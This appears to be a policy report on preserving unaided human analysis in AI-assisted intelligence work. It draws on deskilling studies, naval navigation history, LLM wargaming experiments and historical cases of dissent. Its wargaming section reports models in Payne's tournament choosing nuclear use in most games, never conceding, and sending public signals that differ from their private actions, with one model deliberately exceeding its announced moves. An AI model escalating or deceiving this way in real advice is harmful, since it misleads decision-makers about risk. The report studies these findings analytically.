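The most direct evidence on experienced people who use AI comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which software can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

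If the software caused the whole fall, this is a serious loss after only three months. But the study used existing records and had no comparison group, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations beforehand and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI, and fell back to 36.3 per cent without it. The remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients,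 so these doctors showed neither a lasting improvement nor a loss of skill. The trial can't rule out a modest loss, though, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegians had given it up entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software.

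If so, that favours a standing human-only cell as an agency's fallback over one assembled in an emergency from whoever is on duty. An analyst who uses AI every day and loses it on the night of a crisis resembles the Polish doctors, while the members of a standing cell are closer to the Norwegians. The evidence is thin, however, because spotting a polyp takes seconds and is mostly visual, and neither study involved a language model.

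### What newcomers don't learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, gave 52 programmers two short tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67, according to Anthropic's summary, and the AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. People who are meant to catch a model's mistakes need the equivalent skill in analysis.

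How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Twelve participants left most of the coding or debugging to the assistant, and their groups averaged between 24 and 39 per cent on the quiz. Another twelve asked it for explanations or worked to understand its code, and their groups averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. But participants chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have learned more because they were more curious.

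Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern with a larger sample and a simpler task. In their second experiment, 585 people worked through fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, the people who had been using it solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had never had it. Users who had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. In a reading-comprehension experiment, people also did worse unaided work after having AI help.

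The participants had no stake in doing well, and some of the drop probably came from annoyance or reduced effort rather than lost ability. The session lasted about 15 minutes. An analyst spends years learning how a foreign missile force behaves, and no experiment has followed anyone for that long.

There is also evidence in AI's favour. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later examinations, though the study included only six doctors. This may be because the software marks a growth while the trainee is looking at it, so the trainee immediately sees what they missed. Analysts don't get this feedback when a language model gives them a finished paragraph. An agency could provide similar feedback by having new analysts write their own assessment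 before a model criticises it.

Managers may not notice if newcomers aren't learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and little about whether they are forming new ones. A second-year analyst with a good AI model may write papers as polished as a veteran's. Questions in the margins of returned drafts were a large part of an analyst's training, and a senior colleague who used to return three drafts may now return only one.

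### The Navy and the sextant

The US Navy dropped a manual skill because a machine did it better, then partly brought it back. The skill was celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant. By 1995 the Global Positioning System (GPS) could fix a position to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant gets within about 1.5 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). The Naval Academy cut its full course in 1998, after its superintendent consulted ship commanders, and added lessons on computer navigation. By 2006 the Navy had stopped teaching celestial navigation altogether.

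The U.S. Navy resumed training ships' navigators in celestial navigation in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015. The academy's instructors feared cyberattacks, and the electronic systems had no backup. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, adds that electrical faults and satellite failures are more likely to cause trouble than hackers.

The Navy brought back much less celestial navigation training than the headlines implied. Academy students got three hours of theory within a broader navigation course, and the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator found that those hours didn't include using a sextant. Officers at the Surface Warfare School in Rhode Island got 26 hours, with sextant practice. The Navy thus introduced everyone to the subject and taught a smaller group the skill. This division seems sensible for analysts too, provided that nobody mistakes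 the introduction for the full training. Analysts won't learn to assess a missile force without a model from a slide presentation on the value of independent thinking.

The Navy also got help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy. A private foundation that had kept the skill alive closed in 2002, after its old navigators had died. If all the intelligence agencies adopt AI within the same few years, none will be able to borrow teachers from the others. This is a good reason for at least one agency, or a university that trains analysts, to keep teaching analysis without AI.

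Teaching a skill again doesn't ensure that people practice it. Since 2015, the Navy has required ships to do a full day's work in celestial navigation every day. Buppert's *Back to Basics* relays a January 2025 article from the magazine *Proceedings* about an instructor who asked more than 1,000 students on courses for ships' navigators whether they had ever done a full day's work of this kind. Fewer than half had, and most admitted that it was the first part of the job they gave up when paperwork piled up. The Navy has kept adding training, and in 2026 the Department of War reported that the Navy's surface navigation course had grown from five weeks to seven. But analysts are at least as short of time as navigators, and they would probably skip an exercise without AI just as readily if nobody checked.

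### Which skills to let go

One could reply that people are right to abandon most skills that machines take over. Few analysts miss cutting up newspapers for the files, and unaided practice takes time away from learning to use better tools. The Navy's decision in 1998 was defensible because classroom time was limited and GPS was thousands of times more accurate.

The answer depends on what the fallback is for. If the model is unavailable, because of a cut cable or another dispute with a supplier, analysts need to keep the work going at a tolerable standard, and they may be able to use a different model. If the model is available but wrong, they need to notice. A sextant helps navigators in both situations, and the Massachusetts Maritime Academy teaches it as both a backup and a check on the electronics. A sextant accurate to 1.5 miles can't improve on GPS, but it can reveal that a false signal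 has shifted the ship's reported position by 20 miles. A human-only team may similarly be too imprecise to refine a good assessment but able to catch one that is badly wrong.

Analysts therefore don't need to stay able to do everything AI now does. An account reprinted by the Libertarian Institute describes a voyage on which the navigators spent three to four hours a day on hand calculations, and it recommends using the Navy's navigation software for the arithmetic. That software works without a satellite signal, so using it doesn't weaken the backup. For the same reason, a human-only cell can keep its spreadsheets, dictionaries and keyword searches. It should give up only the tools whose errors it is supposed to catch.

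| Skill | Does the fallback need it? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding an original recording | Yes | Plant an error in the transcript |
| Tracing a claim to its first source | Yes | Include five reports that all depend on one informant |
| Thinking of explanations without a list | Yes | Check whether the true one is on the analyst's list |
| Noticing that a routine report is missing | Yes | Remove one |
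| Judging how likely something is | Yes | Score probabilities over many questions |
| Translating or summarising in bulk | No | |
| Searching every image for vehicles | No, but someone must be able to check the few that matter | Include a decoy |
| Formatting and copy-editing | No | |

The U.S. Navy lists celestial navigation tasks by rank. For example, junior petty officers must be able to work out latitude from the noon sun, and more senior ones supervise the day's work. An intelligence agency could write a similar list for analysts in an afternoon, which would at least identify the skills it wants to keep.

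In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) agrees that analysts will need more analytic training as AI spreads, partly because people examine an output less carefully when it matches what they expected. But Ellison wants to teach them which questions each tool can answer, what data it learned from and what its output means. This training would make analysts better users of AI, but an agency would still need to test them without it to find out whether they can do the work themselves.

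### Exercises with the AI switched off

No defence organisation appears to have described an intelligence exercise in which it switched AI off to see how well its analysts coped, though agencies may run such exercises in secret. Recent exercises have mostly added AI. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* describes giving students and instructors two hours of AI training before a wargame, and the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a first experiment that used AI in every part of a game at once. The Army college had parallel groups without AI, but they were there for comparison with the groups that had it.

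Navigation again provides the closest example. Surface Warfare Magazine (2023) describes an officer's plan for a voyage without any electronics, on which the team would do every calculation by hand and plot positions on paper. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) reports plans for a yearlong virtual-reality experiment comparing how much people notice and remember with and without navigation aids.

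An AI-off exercise for analysts can be simple. The trainers could block access to AI models and give 40 analysts four hours to write a page from a file on an invented missile force. The file would contain the original recording of an order, a transcript of it containing the word "rehearse", and three reports that all come from one informant. The trainers would then count how many analysts had replayed the recording and how many had treated the three reports as a single source.

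Exercises should use different faults each time. In the 747 simulator, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest, and Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. If two or three exercises used a mistranslated verb, analysts would learn to find that kind of error, but not necessarily others.

Simply forbidding AI wouldn't work any better here than it did with the conference's peer reviewers. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after stricter warnings. The problem stopped only when the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens.

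### How often, and how to keep score

No study shows how often an analyst should practise. Pilots may go six months without instrument flying before they lose the right to do it, but in the 1971 experiment pilots' skills had declined markedly after four. One working day of practice a month would leave a reasonable margin. That is about 5 per cent of an analyst's time, or two full-time posts for a team of 40. If scores hold steady for a year, the agency could try practice every two months and see whether scores fall.

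Analysts can get some of the practice during ordinary work, with almost no extra time. An analyst who has to commit to a judgement before seeing the model's gets a few minutes of unaided thinking on every task. People who asked for hints in the fraction experiment did about as well afterwards as those who had no AI, which suggests that a little effort may do much to preserve skill.

Scoring is harder, because one exercise is weak evidence of one person's ability. Suppose analysts catch 80 per cent of planted faults this year, and the agency wants to detect any fall to 60 per cent. To have a good prospect of doing so, it would need about 80 chances in each year, or 40 analysts with two faults each. A single analyst who meets two faults a month has only 24 chances a year. Managers should therefore use the scores to judge the workforce and the training, and be cautious about using them in individual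 appraisals. Analysts will also be more tempted to cheat if they expect a bad score to harm their careers.

A falling score wouldn't show that AI was to blame, since the cases might have become harder. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with a useful basic design, in which people solved logic puzzles first without AI, then with the option to ask for help, and then without AI again. People who asked AI for help did worse once they lost it. An agency could improve on this design by randomly assigning half of its new recruits to get AI from the first day and the other half after six months, then testing everyone without AI at the end of the year. With 50 recruits, the experiment would be about as large as Anthropic's. It would also provide the first direct evidence on the question from intelligence work.

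### Would rotation train everyone else?

Rotating analysts through the human-only cell would spread the skill to only a few people each year. If a cell of 12 has three-year postings, four people leave it each year, or 1 per cent of a department of 400 analysts. Shorter postings would train more people, but the cell's members would know their adversary less well.

It might be better to add four training places with three-month attachments, which would take 16 people a year. Reaching the whole department would still take decades, but the places could cover most of a yearly intake of 20 recruits, the people who have never learned to work without AI. The cell shouldn't count the trainees as staff in a crisis, and its senior members would have to spend part of each week teaching.

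Attachments can't replace the monthly practice. If analytical skill fades as instrument-flying skill does, an analyst who learns to work unaided in the spring and then returns to an AI-assisted desk may have lost much of that ability by the autumn.

Former cell members could still be valuable as a reserve in a long crisis. A 12-person cell with three-year postings would have produced about 20 former members after five years. The agency should call up only those who have passed an unaided test in the past few months. Such tests may also help the agency choose new members. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that practice habits linked to AI were associated with slower improvement in most of them, but not in those connected to elite contests that ban AI. This is probably because such contests let in people who use AI to practise more and keep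 out those who use it to avoid practising. An analyst of each kind could hand in equally good AI-assisted papers, and a manager who had seen only the papers wouldn't know which analyst to pick for the cell.

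## Do human red cells play an adversary better than language models do?

Nobody knows, because nobody appears to have had a human red cell and a language model play the same real adversary and then checked which came closer to what the adversary did. Researchers have instead compared models with each other, with human players, or with experts' ideas of how an adversary behaves. Their results suggest that models can produce plausible moves quickly, but that these moves depend heavily on the game's setup. Human role-players don't have a very good record either, and make some of the same mistakes.

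Playing an adversary well can mean winning or doing what the real adversary would do, including its mistakes. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes plans for US service members to fight an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The tournament should show who wins, but a president who sees an adversary dispersing its missile launchers needs to know what that government is likely to do, even if a better strategist would do something else.

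### How a model is set up to play a state

The designer first writes a prompt that tells the model which leader or government it represents, what that government wants, what forces it has and what it believes about its opponent. Each turn, the software sends the model the latest events and a record of earlier ones. The model replies with a move, either picked from a list or written in its own words. Then a person, a set of rules or another model determines what the move achieved, and the next turn begins.

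In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The rules gave territory to whichever side had escalated further that turn, and a large enough lead won the game. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

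### A restrained Russia

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested a standard version of ChatGPT in the role of Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) explains that the prompt gave Russian institutions different weights, with the most for Vladimir Putin's regime, and required one national decision per turn. It also penalised escalation according to the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

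When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage of the boarding and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. This divided the NATO players, some of whom wanted to keep pushing while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found the model's behaviour coherent and recognisably Russian.

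But the specialists also thought the model's Russia was too rational and restrained. It never made a nuclear threat, never sent a personal leader-to-leader message and never reacted out of proportion. One of them compared Russia's real approach to a repeated game of chicken. Some participants felt the model applied the same steady pressure whatever NATO did. It also got facts wrong, for example by offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland.

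No human team played Russia for comparison, so the game can't show that people would have done better. The specialists were also comparing the model with their own idea of how Moscow behaves, which may well be right but which the exercise didn't test.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The models in Payne's tournament showed little restraint. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and 16 games included threats against cities or similar strategic targets. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the models as threatening nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, which understates the result. At least one side made some kind of nuclear signal in every game, and both did in 95 per cent.

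All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models reached it three times, and in two of those the accident rule had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it chose. But in about 650 decisions, no model picked any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started.

### Why the games came out so differently

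The simplest explanation is that each model did roughly what its designers had rewarded. Wolfe thinks the Arctic model was cautious because of the escalation penalty and its training on written text that favours reasoned consensus. In Payne's tournament, the rules favoured the bolder side. Threats against cities also counted in full only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so a player could make its later threats more effective by using a small nuclear weapon first.

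The scenarios also pushed the models toward nuclear use. In one, both players read in the prompt that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action, so nuclear use there mostly shows that the models followed the prompt. Another prompt included a warning of the regime's destruction and an instruction to consider all options.

Deadlines may also have mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that deadlines and scenarios changed together, so the tournament can't fully separate their effects. For example, the prompt urging nuclear action appeared in a deadline scenario.

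A smaller experiment supports the idea that goals matter. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. They avoided war, and did so again when one side, Red, got extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use.

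| Game | What the designers told the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe | Pursue Russia's priorities, with a penalty for escalation | Steady pressure short of war, no nuclear threats |
| Payne | Backing down or losing would be disastrous | Tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Choose your own aims | No war, though some nuclear demonstrations in the first |
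| League and Dawson, third version | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear use |

League and Dawson say they ran each version too few times to settle the question. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only whether the players get a goal and whether they choose from a list. Those runs would be cheap, and surprisingly, nobody seems to have done them yet.

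Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suspect that the training text is the cause instead. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to end a war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn an exaggerated version of how leaders think. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because League and Dawson's players found ways out of the crisis until they were given a goal. The two causes could work together, if a goal prompts a model to draw on the more aggressive part of its training text.

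The effect of the prompt is a serious problem for a red cell. If analysts want to know how cautious the rival government will be and write an escalation penalty into the prompt, the size of the penalty is already their answer. The model's behaviour will partly reflect that answer, presented as a detailed and convincing story. Even if they leave the penalty out, the designers of the rules have still decided what counts as success.

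### Answers that change when somebody asks again

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for a single decision in each of 76 escalation scenarios, varying which country was making the decision. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. GPT-5.2, one of the eight, had used them in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament.

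Part of this gap comes from counting whole games in one study and single answers in the other. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, so each offered about 32 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If players did so 2 per cent of the time, and each decision were independent, the chance of nuclear use at some point in the game would be 1 − 0.98³², or 48 per cent. A choice that looks very rare in a test of single decisions can therefore be common in a long crisis. The remaining difference, between 48 and 95 per cent, presumably reflects Payne's rules and scenarios and the way fighting in one turn leads to more in the next.

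Jensen and colleagues also put every question to each model five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and the rate ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek's model to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An analyst who ran the launcher crisis through such a model could get a warning of nuclear threats on one run and a proposal for talks on the next.

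People are inconsistent too, and nobody put these questions to human experts repeatedly. Consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since Gemini gave the steadiest answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. But the finding means that an analyst can learn very little from a single run.

Details unrelated to the adversary's intentions can also change the outcome. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixed the first nine rounds of a crisis, asked models to decide the tenth, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), moving from two players to several raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. That increase might reflect how international politics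 works, but an analyst who leaves out a minor ally to save time could change the result without meaning to.

The newest models named in these tests are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released much stronger models, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them. Stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes like the one about Polish gas. They may not depend any less on the prompt, though, because a more capable model may be better at pursuing whatever goal the prompt gives it.

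### Models beside 214 experts

The largest comparison of language models with people, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), is now quite old. In it, 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia formed 48 teams and played through a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. Each team advised the US president twice, first on how to respond to Chinese militia boats approaching a carrier group, and then on what to do after an American autonomous weapon killed some of the militiamen.

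The models and the people chose many of the same actions. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did. The more advanced GPT-4 matched the teams on only ten, and GPT-4o on nine, so a more advanced model doesn't necessarily act more like people do. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the new weapon pick targets automatically.

When Lamparth and colleagues described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices didn't change significantly, so such models can't be much use for playing a particular leader. When a model wrote out the team's discussion, the imaginary players hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony".

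Newer models seem to respond more to the role they are given. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. In a small sample of written answers, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Mentioning the policy is at least an attempt to play the country, but it relies on what China has announced. Part of a red cell's job is to ask whether a government would keep to its announcements in a crisis.

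Lamparth and colleagues also tested whether instructions reduce escalation. The president's briefing listed three priorities: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. When the prompt included these priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and the two newer models were less likely to choose the option of holding fire unless fired upon. Perhaps the first priority influenced the models most. The penalty in the Arctic game seems to have worked better, though nobody ran that game without it.

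Instructions of this kind are more useful for an adviser than for a model playing an adversary. An agency would want its own AI adviser to be careful about war. But a careful model is the wrong choice to play a reckless opponent, and the agency may not know in advance whether its opponent is reckless.

The experts in this study played Americans, and China's moves came from prepared text. The comparison therefore shows how closely models imitate American officials in a game, but not how well the experts or the models would play China.

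### How well do people predict an adversary?

People who try to imagine themselves in an opponent's position are surprisingly bad at predicting its decisions. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, asked participants to do this for the parties in nine real conflicts. Naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31 per cent of the time and second-year university students 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing.

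Acting out the conflict worked much better. When groups of novices played the different roles and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. Most of the conflicts were things like pay disputes and company takeovers, so the figure may not hold for a nuclear crisis. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a red cell should act out the exchange instead of asking one analyst what the other leader is thinking. In the launcher case, four members of the cell could spend an hour playing the rival leadership while four others played the president's advisers. They would need to disagree with each other more than the imaginary players in the 2024 simulations did.

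Mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons as the analyst would, is a common mistake. The mistaken estimate of September 1962 on missiles in Cuba is an often-cited example, because the analysts relied largely on the argument that placing them there was too risky to be sensible. Kent later argued that the real misjudgement was Khrushchev's. That is a fair defence of the analysts' logic, but a red cell is supposed to anticipate the adversary's misjudgements too. Israel's official assessment in 2023 that Hamas was deterred may have been a similar mistake.

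So the specialists' complaint that the Arctic game's Russia was too rational also applies to some of the best-known human failures. Models can also wrongly assume that an adversary thinks as they do. In Payne's tournament, Claude repeatedly and deliberately went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor judgement. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but predicted another empty threat and suffered a nuclear attack that turn.

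Human players also behave differently in a game than they would in office. League and Dawson point out that games push people to act, whereas real governments often wait. Players' moods and backgrounds vary, and no organisation can run enough human games to average out these differences. Panda and Reddie mention anecdotal evidence that players overstate leaders' willingness to use nuclear weapons, as governments' public statements do. A human red cell that predicts a nuclear strike may therefore be wrong for some of the same reasons as a model.

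An agency could compare human red cells with language models directly on ordinary disputes. Each month it might give a human cell and a model the same file on a foreign government about to make a decision, ask both for the likeliest move, and score them once the government acts. The events would have to be recent, because a model may otherwise recall what happened. League and Dawson saw an extreme case of this in a set of Napoleonic games, where the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation on the board. If the human cell were right 60 per cent of the time and the model 45 per cent, the agency would need around 170 questions to be reasonably sure of the difference. That would take several years at a few questions a month, but much less time if several desks took part.

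### Is a game without people a wargame?

Panda and Reddie consider games played only by models a category error. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, and expect that any nuclear war in the near future would be fought by people. They care more about players' reasons than their decisions, which is why organisers question the players afterwards. On this view, Payne's tournament is good evidence about three models but very little about Washington or Moscow. Payne largely agrees that the models need calibrating against human behaviour before anyone uses them to study it.

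Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further and doubts that models will ever play open-ended political games as experts do. Human players hold grudges, like some colleagues more than others, and forget things, as do the officials they represent. A model may know far more than any official, which makes it less realistic in the role. This is a good point about current practice, but "ever" seems too strong. A designer can restrict what a model knows and give it a grudge, and nobody has shown that the result must be worse than a military officer playing a foreign minister.

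League and Dawson reply that wargames are used to study decision-makers, who may increasingly be people working with AI. If a rival's general staff asks a model for options, knowing what that model tends to suggest would help predict the staff's choices. A human-only red cell could miss the model's influence entirely. This is probably the best argument for including models in a red cell, although an outsider would have to guess which model the rival uses, what prompt it receives and how often the rival's leaders take its advice.

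The two sides agree more than "category error" suggests, because both say that model-only games measure models. Their disagreement matters for a president only if somebody presents such a game as a forecast of what a foreign leader will do. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. One concern is that a model may both choose the moves and decide what they achieve. If it wrongly predicts that a show of force makes opponents back down, it will order the show of force and then report that the opponent backed down.

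Agreement between human and model games is easy to overrate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that tabletop exercises bore out one result of the model runs, that nuclear use is most plausible when a threat is critical but not existential. But the same person drew the conclusions from both, and the models had probably been trained on many of the books that shaped the exercises.

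### Models for the moves, people for the motives

A sensible compromise would be to let models generate many possible moves and have people judge which ones the adversary has reason to make. Tools for this exist, such as Snow Globe, a system in which language models play open-ended wargames. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that finds technology for American intelligence, have worked on it. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes people playing alongside or against simulated characters as a way to learn how analysts and AI can work together. Since people or models can take any part, an agency could also use Snow Globe to compare a human Red team with an artificial one.

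Practitioners have begun to divide the work in a similar way. *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), a post on the wargaming blog Turn Zero, says AI can build scenarios and play a decent Red cell, but leaves people to find the sponsor's real question and to separate genuine insight from effects of the game's design. Panda and Reddie would also let models help a human red team think through an adversary's responses.

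Models are good at producing a long list of possible moves. Suppose a model would suggest some unusual move, such as dispersing the launchers to provoke a premature American alert, in 1 per cent of runs. In 200 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. A dozen tired people might never think of it. But a move that the model has no chance of suggesting won't appear in 2,000 runs either, and people reading the list can't tell that it is missing. If every agency's red cell used models whose errors overlap, the red cells would tend to miss the same moves.

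The frequencies are much less useful than the list. If the rival stands down in 140 of the 200 runs, the 70 per cent measures how often one model produces that outcome under one prompt, and it would be a mistake to present it to the president as the chance that the real rival will stand down. More runs would make the figure more precise, but they wouldn't make the model behave any more like the rival leader.

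People would then ask what each move would do for the leader who has to order it. In the launcher case, a specialist might know that the missile force's commander lost face in last year's exercise, or that the leader's rivals are meeting next week. Such facts could make a provocative move attractive even if it is poor strategy. A model could use them too, but someone would have to realise that they matter and put them in the prompt. The specialist's judgement also needs testing, since experts in Green and Armstrong's study did little better than guessing when they merely thought about the other side's position.

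Analysts in a cell that works this way choose among possibilities that a model has supplied, so the cell isn't a human-only check. This may be a worthwhile trade-off for a red cell that only has to provoke thought, like the CIA's.

If the agency also wants the independent estimate, the most important thing is for the cell to finish its own work before reading the model's. Its members could spend the first hour acting out the crisis, write down the moves they expect and their reasons, and lock that version. They would then open the model's 200 runs and write a second version that adds whatever they had missed. The president should see that the first version is a human-only judgement and the second is AI-assisted. In every crisis, the cell would have to keep its members from reading the model's list early, which will be hard when the list is ready in ten minutes and their own work takes an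 hour.

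## Do leaders listen to human dissent against an AI-assisted assessment?

Leaders sometimes listen to dissent, but in the best-documented cases they rarely acted on it for long. Nobody appears to have published a study in which real leaders chose between a human-only dissent and an AI-assisted consensus. The available evidence comes from older disputes between people and from advice-taking experiments, mostly with members of the public. It suggests that leaders are more likely to heed dissent when the dissenters clearly believe it and when it leaves the leader an acceptable course of action.

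### George Ball and Vietnam

In the autumn of 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a memorandum of about 75 pages that challenged every assumption behind American policy in Vietnam and included a plan for getting out. Ball recalls in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Interview I* (1971) that he dictated it at home in the early hours because he couldn't use the office or his staff. He sent it to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. McNamara was horrified that anybody had put such ideas on paper.

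Two weeks later William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, circulated a 42-page paper of his own. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the paper did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments.

President Johnson was busy with an election and, by Ball's account, first saw the memorandum in January 1965, when an aide passed it on. He read it twice. After that Ball sent him a new paper every few weeks, each opposing a particular escalation, and Johnson knew them well enough to challenge Ball on page nine or page fourteen without looking at the text. So Ball had about as much access as any dissenter could hope for. Two or three times Johnson told the meeting that Ball was right and that they would not go ahead, but they did go ahead a couple of weeks later, after events had moved on and pressure had built up. Ball thought he had slowed the process.

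Ball gave this estimate of his own influence in 1971, when having opposed the war was something to be proud of. But the later record fits it. *This Day In History* quotes him warning Johnson on 1 July 1965 that no one could promise victory "no matter how many hundred thousand" foreign troops the United States sent. Johnson was then close to raising the number of troops from 70,000 to over 200,000, according to Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. When Johnson's advisers met on 21 July, McNamara handed out his recommendations and said that five senior officials and commanders had already endorsed them (Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*), and Johnson took his advice.

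Ball's interview suggests two reasons why he lost. First, whenever he objected to a proposal, McNamara asked what he would do instead, and Ball's answer was to cut the country's losses and leave, which nobody else at the top would consider. Second, Johnson liked to call him "my devil's advocate". Ball meant everything he argued, but he believed that after a newspaper columnist revealed that the memorandum existed, the White House wanted people to think he was arguing the other side as a matter of routine.

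Ball wasn't always right. In early 1966, in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, he warned that sustained bombing of North Vietnam would "more than likely" lead to war with China. The bombing resumed, and China did not go to war. Johnson could fairly have held this against him, although Ball was right about the more important question.

### The State Department and Iraq's aluminium tubes

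Ball was arguing about what a war would achieve, which nobody could check in advance. In October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on a question that was easier to check. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, citing its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The bureau found no compelling case for such a programme. It accepted the view of the Energy Department's engineers that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were more likely meant for artillery rockets.

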